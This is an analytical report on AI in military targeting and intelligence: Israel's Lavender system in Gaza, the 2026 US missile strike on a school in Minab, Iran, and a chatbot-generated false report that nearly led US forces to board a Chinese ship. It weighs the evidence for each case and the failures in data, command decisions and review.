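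The Guardian's article isn't independent corroboration, because it relies mainly on the same six officers, whose accounts Abraham shared with the paper before publication. Dwoskin spoke to more than a dozen people and saw documents, although some of the sources could overlap. A writer for the London Review of Books found other sources who confirmed that the tools exist. One said his unit's surveillance list became a target list because the commander wanted to show some success, although many people on it had no part in Hamas's military operations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. The combined testimony makes it very likely that some units skipped the old checks, but it can't show how many did or for how long.

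According to UN data, 6,120 of the people who died in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. This fits the officers' description of attacks on family homes, but it can't show whether Lavender had marked someone in a given house or whether that person was a militant.

The death toll is now less disputed. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Ben Daniel writes that in January Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. But the ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians, so even an exact total wouldn't give the share of people whom the army misidentified.

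### Missing checks and permissive limits on civilian deaths

Better identity checks would have prevented some civilian deaths but probably not most of them, because the army also allowed its forces to kill many civilians in strikes on correctly identified militants. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Previously, the army had accepted no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. For senior commanders, it sometimes approved more than 100, and one source put the number at about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. The military, by contrast, claims that its limits never reached the hundreds.

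To separate the two effects, suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each with one marked man and ten civilians inside, and kills everyone in them. Suppose also that Lavender wrongly marked ten of the men, who were civilians too.

| | Wrong men | Other civilians | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 strikes on real militants | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 strikes on the wrong man | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

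A perfect identity check would have stopped the ten mistaken strikes and prevented 110 deaths, or 11 percent of the total. If Lavender was wrong about 30 men, the check would have prevented 330 of 1,030 deaths, or 32 percent. A limit of five civilians per strike would have ruled out all 100 strikes if somebody had counted the people in the houses correctly.

B.'s experience supports this. He said the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week, and officers found it hard to attack because they couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit again.

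The two causes also made each other worse. A high limit matters more when an army has tens of thousands of names, and the army could produce that many only because nobody had to investigate each one. The limit also depends on an estimate of who is in the house, so even a strict limit can fail when software estimates five people but 20 are there.

### Stored calls, language models and later wars

Unit 8200 has since collected more raw intelligence and given commanders more ways to use it. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) describes an investigation that found the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Microsoft's cloud service since 2022. According to Lawfare, the recordings took up thousands of terabytes. Sources said the unit used them to identify bombing targets in Gaza and to justify some killings afterward. Amnesty International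 reports that Microsoft later ended some of the services involved.

An archive like this could improve vetting, since an analyst who is unsure who is using a phone can listen to older calls. But an officer can also easily start with a suspect, or a dead man, and look for something incriminating. With years of calls to search, the officer will often find an ambiguous remark about almost anybody.

Other software lets commanders read raw intelligence directly. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that small language models transcribe calls in the West Bank and translate them into Hebrew. Commanders who don't know Arabic can then choose people to arrest without the material first going through Unit 8200's language centers, as it used to. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month".

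The unit was also training a much larger model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about particular people. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the investigation couldn't establish whether the army had begun to use it. The military replied that professionals lead a "rigorous process" whenever it uses such tools.

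In 2026, Israel also used AI in its wars in Iran and Lebanon. According to Ground News' summary of a report by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, *Israel Used Secret AI Platform to Hunt Iranian Leaders*, the military's "data factory" combines streams of data and processes strike plans and targets. Cyberoo, a security company, describes the same reporting as evidence that the military turned the infrastructure it built for Gaza into a permanent platform. A senior Israeli officer told Ynetnews that the pace, scope and precision of the strikes would have been impossible without automated tools.

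The spread of the software doesn't prove that the 20-second reviews spread with it. Israel tracked Iranian leaders by combining a new AI platform with information from recruited insiders and from hacked street cameras and payment systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Following a few well-known people through several kinds of source is closer to the old incrimination process than to working through a list of 37,000 names. New Lines Magazine's *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* examined attacks in Lebanon that Israel had described as targeted. The damage ranged from a single destroyed room to flattened residential buildings.

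## How did a school stay on the US target list in 2026?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. It had been a school for years, but a US intelligence record still listed it as military.

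The Pentagon had not released its report on the strike by September, so the history of that record comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published investigations in June and September, and CNN published one in July. Their sources agree on most points, but several were describing the same internal inquiry, so the reports are only partly independent. The satellite images and the names of the dead are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

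### The strike and the death toll

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff called parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Many parents were still on their way when the missiles hit. According to Just Security, the principal moved students into a prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room. Accounts differ on the time, from soon after 10 a.m. to almost 11:30, and on whether two or three missiles struck.

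Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided weapons, not missiles that had gone astray. The New York Times (2026) reported that the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building itself was on a US target list (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

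The published death tolls range from 155 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name. The prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156 in April, and Middle East Eye's *Iran revises Minab school bombing death toll to 155* gives 155, with almost the same breakdown. The one-person difference seems to be a six-month-old fetus that the prosecutor counted. The highest total, 182, comes from Iranian state media, as quoted in Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

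| Source of the count | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian media, revised (Middle East Eye) | 155 | 120 |
| Minab County prosecutor (Airwars) | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, updated in October 2026 | 157–168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian officials in March (The New York Times) | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media (Cohen) | 182 | 168 |

The last row probably contains a mistake. Iranian media first gave 168 as the total number of dead, and some later reports gave it as the number of children. The range of 157 to 168 has the best support, because Airwars built its list name by name and compared it with the prosecutor's.

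In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave a different account, testifying that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. There was certainly a military target nearby. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighboring IRGC compound. But missiles stored nearby wouldn't make the school a lawful target, and they don't explain why US records labeled the building as military.

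### How a naval building became a school

Satellite images show that the building changed over several years. The table combines this evidence with what officials have told reporters about the US record.

| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | Naval facility |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance are visible | No change |
| 2017 | The walls and entrances that separate the school appear complete | No change |
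| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings are visible | No change |
| 2019 | The school is in use | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool |
| 2019 to 2026 | The school is in use | Staff review the site several times but don't correct the record |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children are visible in the yard | No change |
| February 2026 | Missiles destroy the school | Software warns that target records are old, and senior officers approve the strikes |

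The images from 2013, 2016 and 2025 appear in CNN's July investigation, which Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarizes. The 2017 and 2018 details come from Bloomberg's September investigation, as retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The New York Times found further signs in its own review, including three new public entrances and the removal of watchtowers. Officials told the Times that the building was not always used as a school, and the school's exact opening date is unclear.

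The school was still less than 100 yards from the base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). This makes the mistake easier to understand, since a wall could also separate two units inside a military compound, and a soccer field could be for soldiers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers who didn't compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

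Satellite images showed playground markings and children in the yard, which are hard to explain on a naval base. Analysts could also have identified the school without satellites. It had its own website, as Ali and Stewart (2026) point out in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, and it appeared in Iranian business listings.

The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the school had painted its walls and marked out a playground. The age of the imagery may not have been the main problem, because an analyst who examined it closely and asked what the building was for might have found the mistake without newer pictures.

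### The 2019 note and the database that never received it

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The agency has been building a successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate much of this work. The move to MARS is years behind schedule, so official target data still depended on MIDB when the war began.

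In 2019, an analyst noticed that the naval facility in Minab seemed to have become a school. According to Bloomberg's June investigation, which The Decoder summarizes from the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Staff who opened the target's record therefore couldn't see the analyst's note.

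MIDB's access rules help explain how a correct observation could leave the record unchanged. Under the 2016 rules, only the responsible producer could change a controlled record, so a remark in another tool had no effect unless somebody turned it into a formal correction and the producer accepted it. The analyst had observed the kind of change in function that was supposed to lead to new vetting, but the observation apparently never reached the people who could order that vetting.

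Staff then reviewed the site several more times without correcting the record, according to a July letter from 25 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kaine (2026), one of the signers, wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens next.

Repeated reviews may have failed because each reviewer started from the same record. Someone who reads "naval facility" and then looks at a picture of buildings beside a naval base will see a naval facility. Such a review adds little new information, like the dependent check in the invented territory. To find the mistake, a reviewer needed information from outside the record, such as the 2019 note, the school's website or a series of images over time.

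Like the Minab record, other US target data has been neglected. The Decoder reports that some US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. Asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson said in general terms that assigned analysts do thorough analysis. The New York Times reports that before the war the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy was a low priority.

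An entry on the no-strike list could have protected the school even though its record in MIDB was wrong. But Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. A US official told the AP that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

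As the war approached, analysts had thousands of targets to update and couldn't finish in time. They started with the records they considered most urgent, those for moving targets that forces would probably strike first and for places that directly threatened US troops. According to Harici's account of the CNN report, fixed facilities came later, and nobody updated the information on the IRGC site beside the school.

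Checking mobile targets first makes sense because a missile launcher can drive away overnight, while a naval base stays where it is. The base's record can wait a few days if the strike waits too. But US forces struck the Minab compound on the first day, before analysts had done the check they had postponed.

Both MIDB and MARS indicated when old information needed updating before use, and the target development platform displayed automatic alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report that the intelligence had been gathered years earlier and "needed to be re-vetted". Adding a target to a strike list required a senior officer's approval, which senior commanders gave despite the warnings.

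Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. Both sources also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. CENTCOM declined to comment. A White House official said the inquiry was still open and that the United States does not target civilians.

These warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, not the use of the building. If commanders saw only these warnings, they didn't knowingly approve an attack on a school, but they accepted a risk that nobody had measured. An alert that appears on thousands of records also does little to help an officer find the dangerous ones. Staff could have sorted the flagged targets, starting with buildings near homes or public roads, or left the flagged buildings off the list for the first day.

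The bypass may also have broken the military's own rules. If the age limits in the 2016 instruction still applied, targets with expired intelligence needed new vetting and validation, not just a senior officer's signature. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM asked the intelligence agencies to vet them formally. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step for the opening strikes of a campaign.

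According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel and find changes. In Minab, that comparison could well have revealed the new walls and entrances. But the software that is best at finding changes runs only after a person has noticed something odd, and a reviewer with one picture and an old label may never ask for it.

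### 1,000 targets in a day, and what staff expected of Maven

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Staff had selected many of the targets long before, so they didn't have to assess them at the first day's pace of one every 86 seconds. The pace mattered mainly because it determined how many old records had to be ready on the same day.

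Maven made this pace easier to reach. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. According to Erfan's summary of the September investigation, staff used to need hours to build and vet lists of proposed targets, but the work now took minutes.

The most specific claim about Maven's part in the strike, from the same summary, is that some CENTCOM staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. Staff who expect such alerts may treat the absence of one as a sign that a record is sound, which is a form of automation bias.

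If CNN's account is right and the databases and targeting platform already displayed warnings about the age of records, a similar warning in Maven would have repeated what commanders had already chosen to disregard. A warning that the record conflicted with other evidence would have been more useful. Many sound targets have 12-year-old records, but a warning such as "recent images show a playground at this naval facility" gives an officer a specific reason to stop.

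Erfan's article lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures behind the strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Its headline overstates these findings by saying the Pentagon blamed AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Lawfare argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

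These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. People and old databases put the school on the target list, and some staff then trusted new software to catch the mistake. Maven may also have ranked the compound highly enough for it to be included in the first day's strikes, but public reporting about Maven's general use in the war is not evidence that this happened in Minab.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

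In 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central office for preventing civilian deaths in US operations. ProPublica reported that the program lost its staff after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. Bryant was among those forced out in spring 2025.

The cuts removed about 90 percent of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

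That reduction could make checking a target list much slower. As a rough estimate, if a specialist spends ten minutes looking at recent images and public maps for each of 1,000 targets, the work takes about 167 hours. Ten people can finish it in two long days, but one person needs more than two weeks. Ten minutes should often be enough to notice a schoolyard, though not to establish what happens inside an unmarked building. The time estimates are a best case, because collecting the images would take extra time and the team also had other duties.

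Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists. But he said the list was already out of date while he worked there, and the Minab record had been wrong since well before the center existed. The missing specialists might have caught the error late, but their absence doesn't explain how it got into the database or why it stayed there for years.

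Targeting staff, like civilian-protection staff, were in short supply. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

Later reviews suggest that the cuts created risks, but they don't establish what happened in Minab. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts reduced readiness and increased risk to missions. In July, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

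### Which change alone would have prevented the strike?

Different reports blame bad data, a command decision, overreliance on software or a shortage of staff, and all of these could have contributed. One way to compare these factors is to ask, for each, whether missiles would still have hit the school that day if that factor alone had been different.

| Change | Would it have prevented the strike? | Main reason for doubt |
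|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note leads to a corrected DIA record | Very probably | The responsible producer might have rejected it |
| Commanders hold back targets with age warnings | Almost certainly on that day | Later vetting might have missed the school again |
| Maven gives another warning about age | Probably not | Commanders had already bypassed such warnings |
| Maven flags a conflict with recent images | Possibly | Somebody still had to act on it |
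| CENTCOM keeps all ten civilian-harm specialists | Possibly | They had to reach this target and persuade a commander |
| Staff get more time but use the same procedure | Uncertain | Reviews over several years had missed the school |

Correcting the record would very probably have taken the school off the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have been removed if the military had identified it as a school. If an attempt to correct the record failed, the most likely reason would be that the responsible producer looked at one analyst's remark, wasn't convinced and left the entry unchanged.

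Holding back the old targets is even more certain to have worked on February 28, because it didn't require anybody to recognize a school. The military would not have aimed missiles at that building until somebody had checked it. It is less clear that the later check would have succeeded, given the record of earlier reviews, but the reviewers would have had images from December 2025 showing children in the yard.

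The decision to bypass the warnings therefore seems to deserve more attention than the faulty note system, although the strike would not have happened without both. Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have saved this school because an analyst happened to notice it. A rule that holds back old records also protects schools and clinics that no analyst has noticed. The New York Times notes that CENTCOM's officers were responsible for checking the information they received from the DIA, and Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

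Commanders could object that under such a rule, waiting for every record would have given Iranian forces time to move equipment or use it. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, where the IRGC's navy could threaten ships. This is a good argument for attacking the boats, launchers and buildings that recent images confirmed as military, but a weaker one for attacking every building in an old compound at once. The United States also chose when the war began, and the senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning it.

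More time before the war would have prevented the strike only if staff had used it to compare the record with new information. The record had been wrong for roughly nine years of peacetime, when analysts had no strike list to finish, and several reviews had left it unchanged.

Other old records may have remained in use after the strike. Military staff normally assess an important strike in three stages. The third is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Nobody had ordered that stage for Minab by early July, according to Cohen. CENTCOM had also restricted investigators' interview findings to a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed part of this criticism and said the independent inquiry was intended to replace the third stage.

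### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The US military made a similar mistake long before it had targeting software like Maven. During the Kosovo war in 1999, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and poor methods and misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake didn't, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, as The New York Times recounts.

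The intended target in Belgrade stood somewhere else, while in Minab the military had the building's location right but was wrong about its use. In both cases, officers received a target from an intelligence agency and didn't confirm for themselves what was there. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance "has suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

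The Belgrade bombing is strong evidence that old data and misplaced trust between agencies can cause such a strike without machine learning, but much weaker evidence that faster targeting makes no difference. Suppose one old record in 500 wrongly lists a school or clinic as a military target. A campaign that strikes 50 targets from these records without checking them has about a 90 percent chance of hitting no schools or clinics, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit two on average.

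## What happens when a chatbot turns raw intelligence into a report?

The false record in Minab was years old and nobody had corrected it. In spring 2026, during the same war, a US analyst created another false record with a chatbot's help, this time of a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

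The story comes from a CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four people familiar with the episode. Other outlets soon retold it, but their articles depend on CNN's and add no independent evidence. The Pentagon and the Special Operations Command branch involved did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

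### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes CNN's findings in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

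Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, and called off the operation.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is hard to assess, because a boarding doesn't have to lead to fighting. But an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds would at least have caused a serious dispute between two nuclear powers.

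The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had written the report. In the other accounts, the analyst at that command wrote it and officials discovered the problem. The newspaper probably misread CNN. It adds that two sources described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft, so each of those facts depends on two people.

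CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its access to classified databases suggests a government system, or at least a commercial model installed on a classified network. A government system wouldn't necessarily have been more reliable, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools may not differ fundamentally from commercial ones.

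CNN also couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear why officials looked into the report so late. If they check such reports before every boarding, the procedure worked, although with little time to spare. If one officer happened to have doubts, another might have let the boarding go ahead.

### How a chatbot can get a cargo wrong

The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for something a language model makes up. But a chatbot that draws on several sources can also reach a false conclusion without making up any of the facts behind it.

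In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps. An online article correctly explains that uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, and an intercepted call mentions the ship and an Iranian engineering firm. The chatbot concludes that the ship is delivering enrichment equipment to Iran. All three sources are real and the chatbot quotes them correctly, but food factories and hospitals also use vacuum pumps, and none of the sources shows what these pumps are for.

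An analyst can catch an invented fact by checking the cited document. That doesn't work for the pumps, because every citation is correct. The analyst would need to know what else such pumps are used for, or ask someone who does. Requiring a citation for every sentence would therefore help against invented facts, but it could make a bad inference look better supported than it is.

Talking to a chatbot can also mislead the analyst. Defense One (2026) cites a February paper from Princeton which found that people who talked to a popular chatbot in its default form became more confident but got no closer to the truth, much as they did when given confirmatory evidence. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks whether its cargo could serve a nuclear program may get a persuasive list of reasons why it could. We don't know what the analyst in this case asked.

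### How often models misstate their sources

Tests on news articles give some idea of how common such errors are. For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which had access to the BBC's website. Nineteen percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Thirteen percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found major accuracy problems in 20 percent.

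These assistants also had to find the right articles, so some of the errors came from poor searching. The software company Vectara runs a narrower test, in which a model must summarize a document using only what is in it. In November 2025, Vectara introduced a version with longer and more technical documents. The best-scoring models added unsupported claims to roughly 3 percent of their summaries on this version, while several of the most capable reasoning models of the time did so in more than 10 percent.

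Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the best current ones probably have lower rates than these. But the testers used published text in complete sentences, while an analyst may give a model a garbled transcript or a manifest full of abbreviations.

Even a low error rate adds up when one document draws on many others. If each summary has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, a daily briefing built from 20 independent summaries has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one. Most of these errors will be harmless, but a reader can't tell in advance which ones.

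### Why the format was convincing

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal. Decision-makers can't observe an enemy's missiles themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe them and interpret what it finds. The commanders in the ship case couldn't look inside the hold, so they relied on an analyst. The analyst had passed part of the work to a chatbot, apparently without making this clear to the report's recipients.

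Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers used to have good reason to trust that format, because writing a proper report took a trained person hours, and much of that time went into checking. Somebody who hadn't examined the sources would have had trouble describing them. A language model can write a plausible description in seconds because it has seen many others.

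The table applies this to some of the features that Directive 203 requires in finished intelligence:

| Part of a report | What a reader reasonably assumes | What a model needs to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the sources | An analyst looked at where the information came from | Examples of similar descriptions |
| A term such as "very likely" | An analyst weighed the evidence | A sentence where the term fits |
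| An alternative explanation | An analyst tried to prove the main judgment wrong | Any plausible alternative |
| A statement of confidence | An analyst knows how good the evidence is | The usual wording |

A model can also do these things properly if it has the right material and somebody checks the result, but the finished report looks the same when it does them badly.

If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's original answer, a commander might well have asked whether anybody had checked it. Formatting the answer as a report removed that warning sign. The ship report seemed to already cover what a reviewer would ask, which is the opposite of the problem with Anton's entry, "Anton, 0.88", where a reviewer had almost nothing to question.

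Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a week that people have vetted, of which three are wrong. Analysts then begin sending another 100 that a chatbot wrote and nobody vetted, of which 20 are wrong. If all 200 look alike, readers will keep trusting them as if 3 percent were wrong, when the true share is 11.5 percent. Once readers learn of the problem, they will have less reason to trust even the vetted reports, because they can't tell which ones those are. A reviewer with time to recheck 50 reports would find about six errors by choosing at random, but about ten if labels made it possible to check only unvetted reports.

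The report format didn't guarantee sound analysis even when people did all the writing. In February 2026, the CIA announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised for failing to meet analytic standards and to be independent of politics (CIA, 2026). A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds of finished reports from the past decade. Critics may dispute the choice, since the board works for the president, but all 19 had been through the agency's normal process. With a chatbot, it takes much less work to produce reports that fail in this way.

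### How far US agencies already use machine-written intelligence

US agencies were using AI-written summaries before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2024) reports that in a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, a contractor used generative AI to give agencies summaries of evidence for potential criminal cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency's head of AI at the time said the work would have been impossible without AI.

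By June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was sending out intelligence products that no person had touched. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said this at a conference. Such products were reaching the highest levels of government, and the agency marked each one with a border that read "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could ask more questions.

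In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The NGA had described intelligence products made with no human involvement ten months earlier, although Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that the CIA's report may have been the first.

Ellis also expects "AI coworkers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. Government Executive (2026) reports that humans will remain part of the process. Ellis promises in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards.

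These tasks are hard to separate from thinking. A report's key judgments are its conclusions, and an analyst who starts from a fluent draft may never work out what they would have concluded without it. Comparing drafts with the standards could be useful, since software can easily detect that a report doesn't describe its sources. But if a model also wrote the draft, it will probably have included a description, and the comparison will show only that the description is there. Somebody has to read the sources to find out whether the description is true.

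Other parts of the government also want to use more AI. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster," according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give leading models to all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. The analyst in the ship case was therefore using AI much as the Pentagon wanted.

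### What labels and review rules apply

The NGA's labels are the most developed of those publicly known. Software automatically fills in each label to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. The agency wouldn't release the template or the full wording.

This distinction would have mattered in the ship case, where readers needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A note that AI had "helped prepare" the report could have meant that it had only tidied the layout.

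Automatic labeling works when one system makes the whole product, but an analyst who copies text from a chatbot into a report has to add the label by hand. The label can also disappear when another office quotes the report in its own summary, just as Anton's intercept became "a reliable contact". And if nearly every product carries a label, readers may stop noticing it.

Even with the label, Whitworth said, a person may need to double-check the model's work when it is used for targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation. An NGA product usually also refers to an image that a reader can inspect. But the ship report described the cargo in words, so checking it meant going back to the manifest and the intercepts.

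No common rule seems to have required anyone to do that. Schuler reports that different organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The Pentagon's principles call for AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but they don't specify what an analyst should check before sending out a report. Directives 203 and 206 apply to finished products regardless of how the analyst writes them. The newer standard on documenting the use of AI covers only open sources, and the ship report also drew on classified intercepts.

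The Maritime Executive also reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Agencies have no common standard and may count these errors differently, so nobody outside them can say how often the errors happen.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded with a letter asking for inspector general investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 policy on AI in national security. The senators want analytic standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Neither people nor models can meet that standard. A more practical rule would require a named analyst to open the original source of any claim that could justify an attack or a boarding.

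### The case for using these tools anyway

The main argument for these tools is that people can read only a small part of what their agencies collect. US officers with experience in the field put the share at 4 percent at most, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Colonel Yishai Kohn of Israel's defense ministry said many possible missions "simply never happened because the manpower didn't exist" to assess the intelligence. Leaving material unread can also get people killed, for example if it contains a warning of an attack or shows that a supposed target is innocent.

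In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe similarly argues that there is no risk-free way to adopt new technology and that the agency cannot delay until one exists. He is right that waiting has drawbacks, but how much risk the agency has to accept depends on what it lets the software do.

Suppose an office collects 10,000 cargo manifests, one per ship, and two of the ships are carrying parts for a weapons program. Analysts who read a random 4 percent, or 400 manifests, have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one of the two ships. Now suppose a model processes all 10,000 and flags 90 percent of real cases and 1 percent of the other ships. It will wrongly flag about 100 ships and will probably flag both of the ships carrying weapons parts. Analysts with time to read 400 manifests can check every flagged one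 themselves and still have most of that time left.

If the same model turned each flag into a finished report, about 98 percent of the reports would be false, and each false one could lead a boarding party to the wrong ship.

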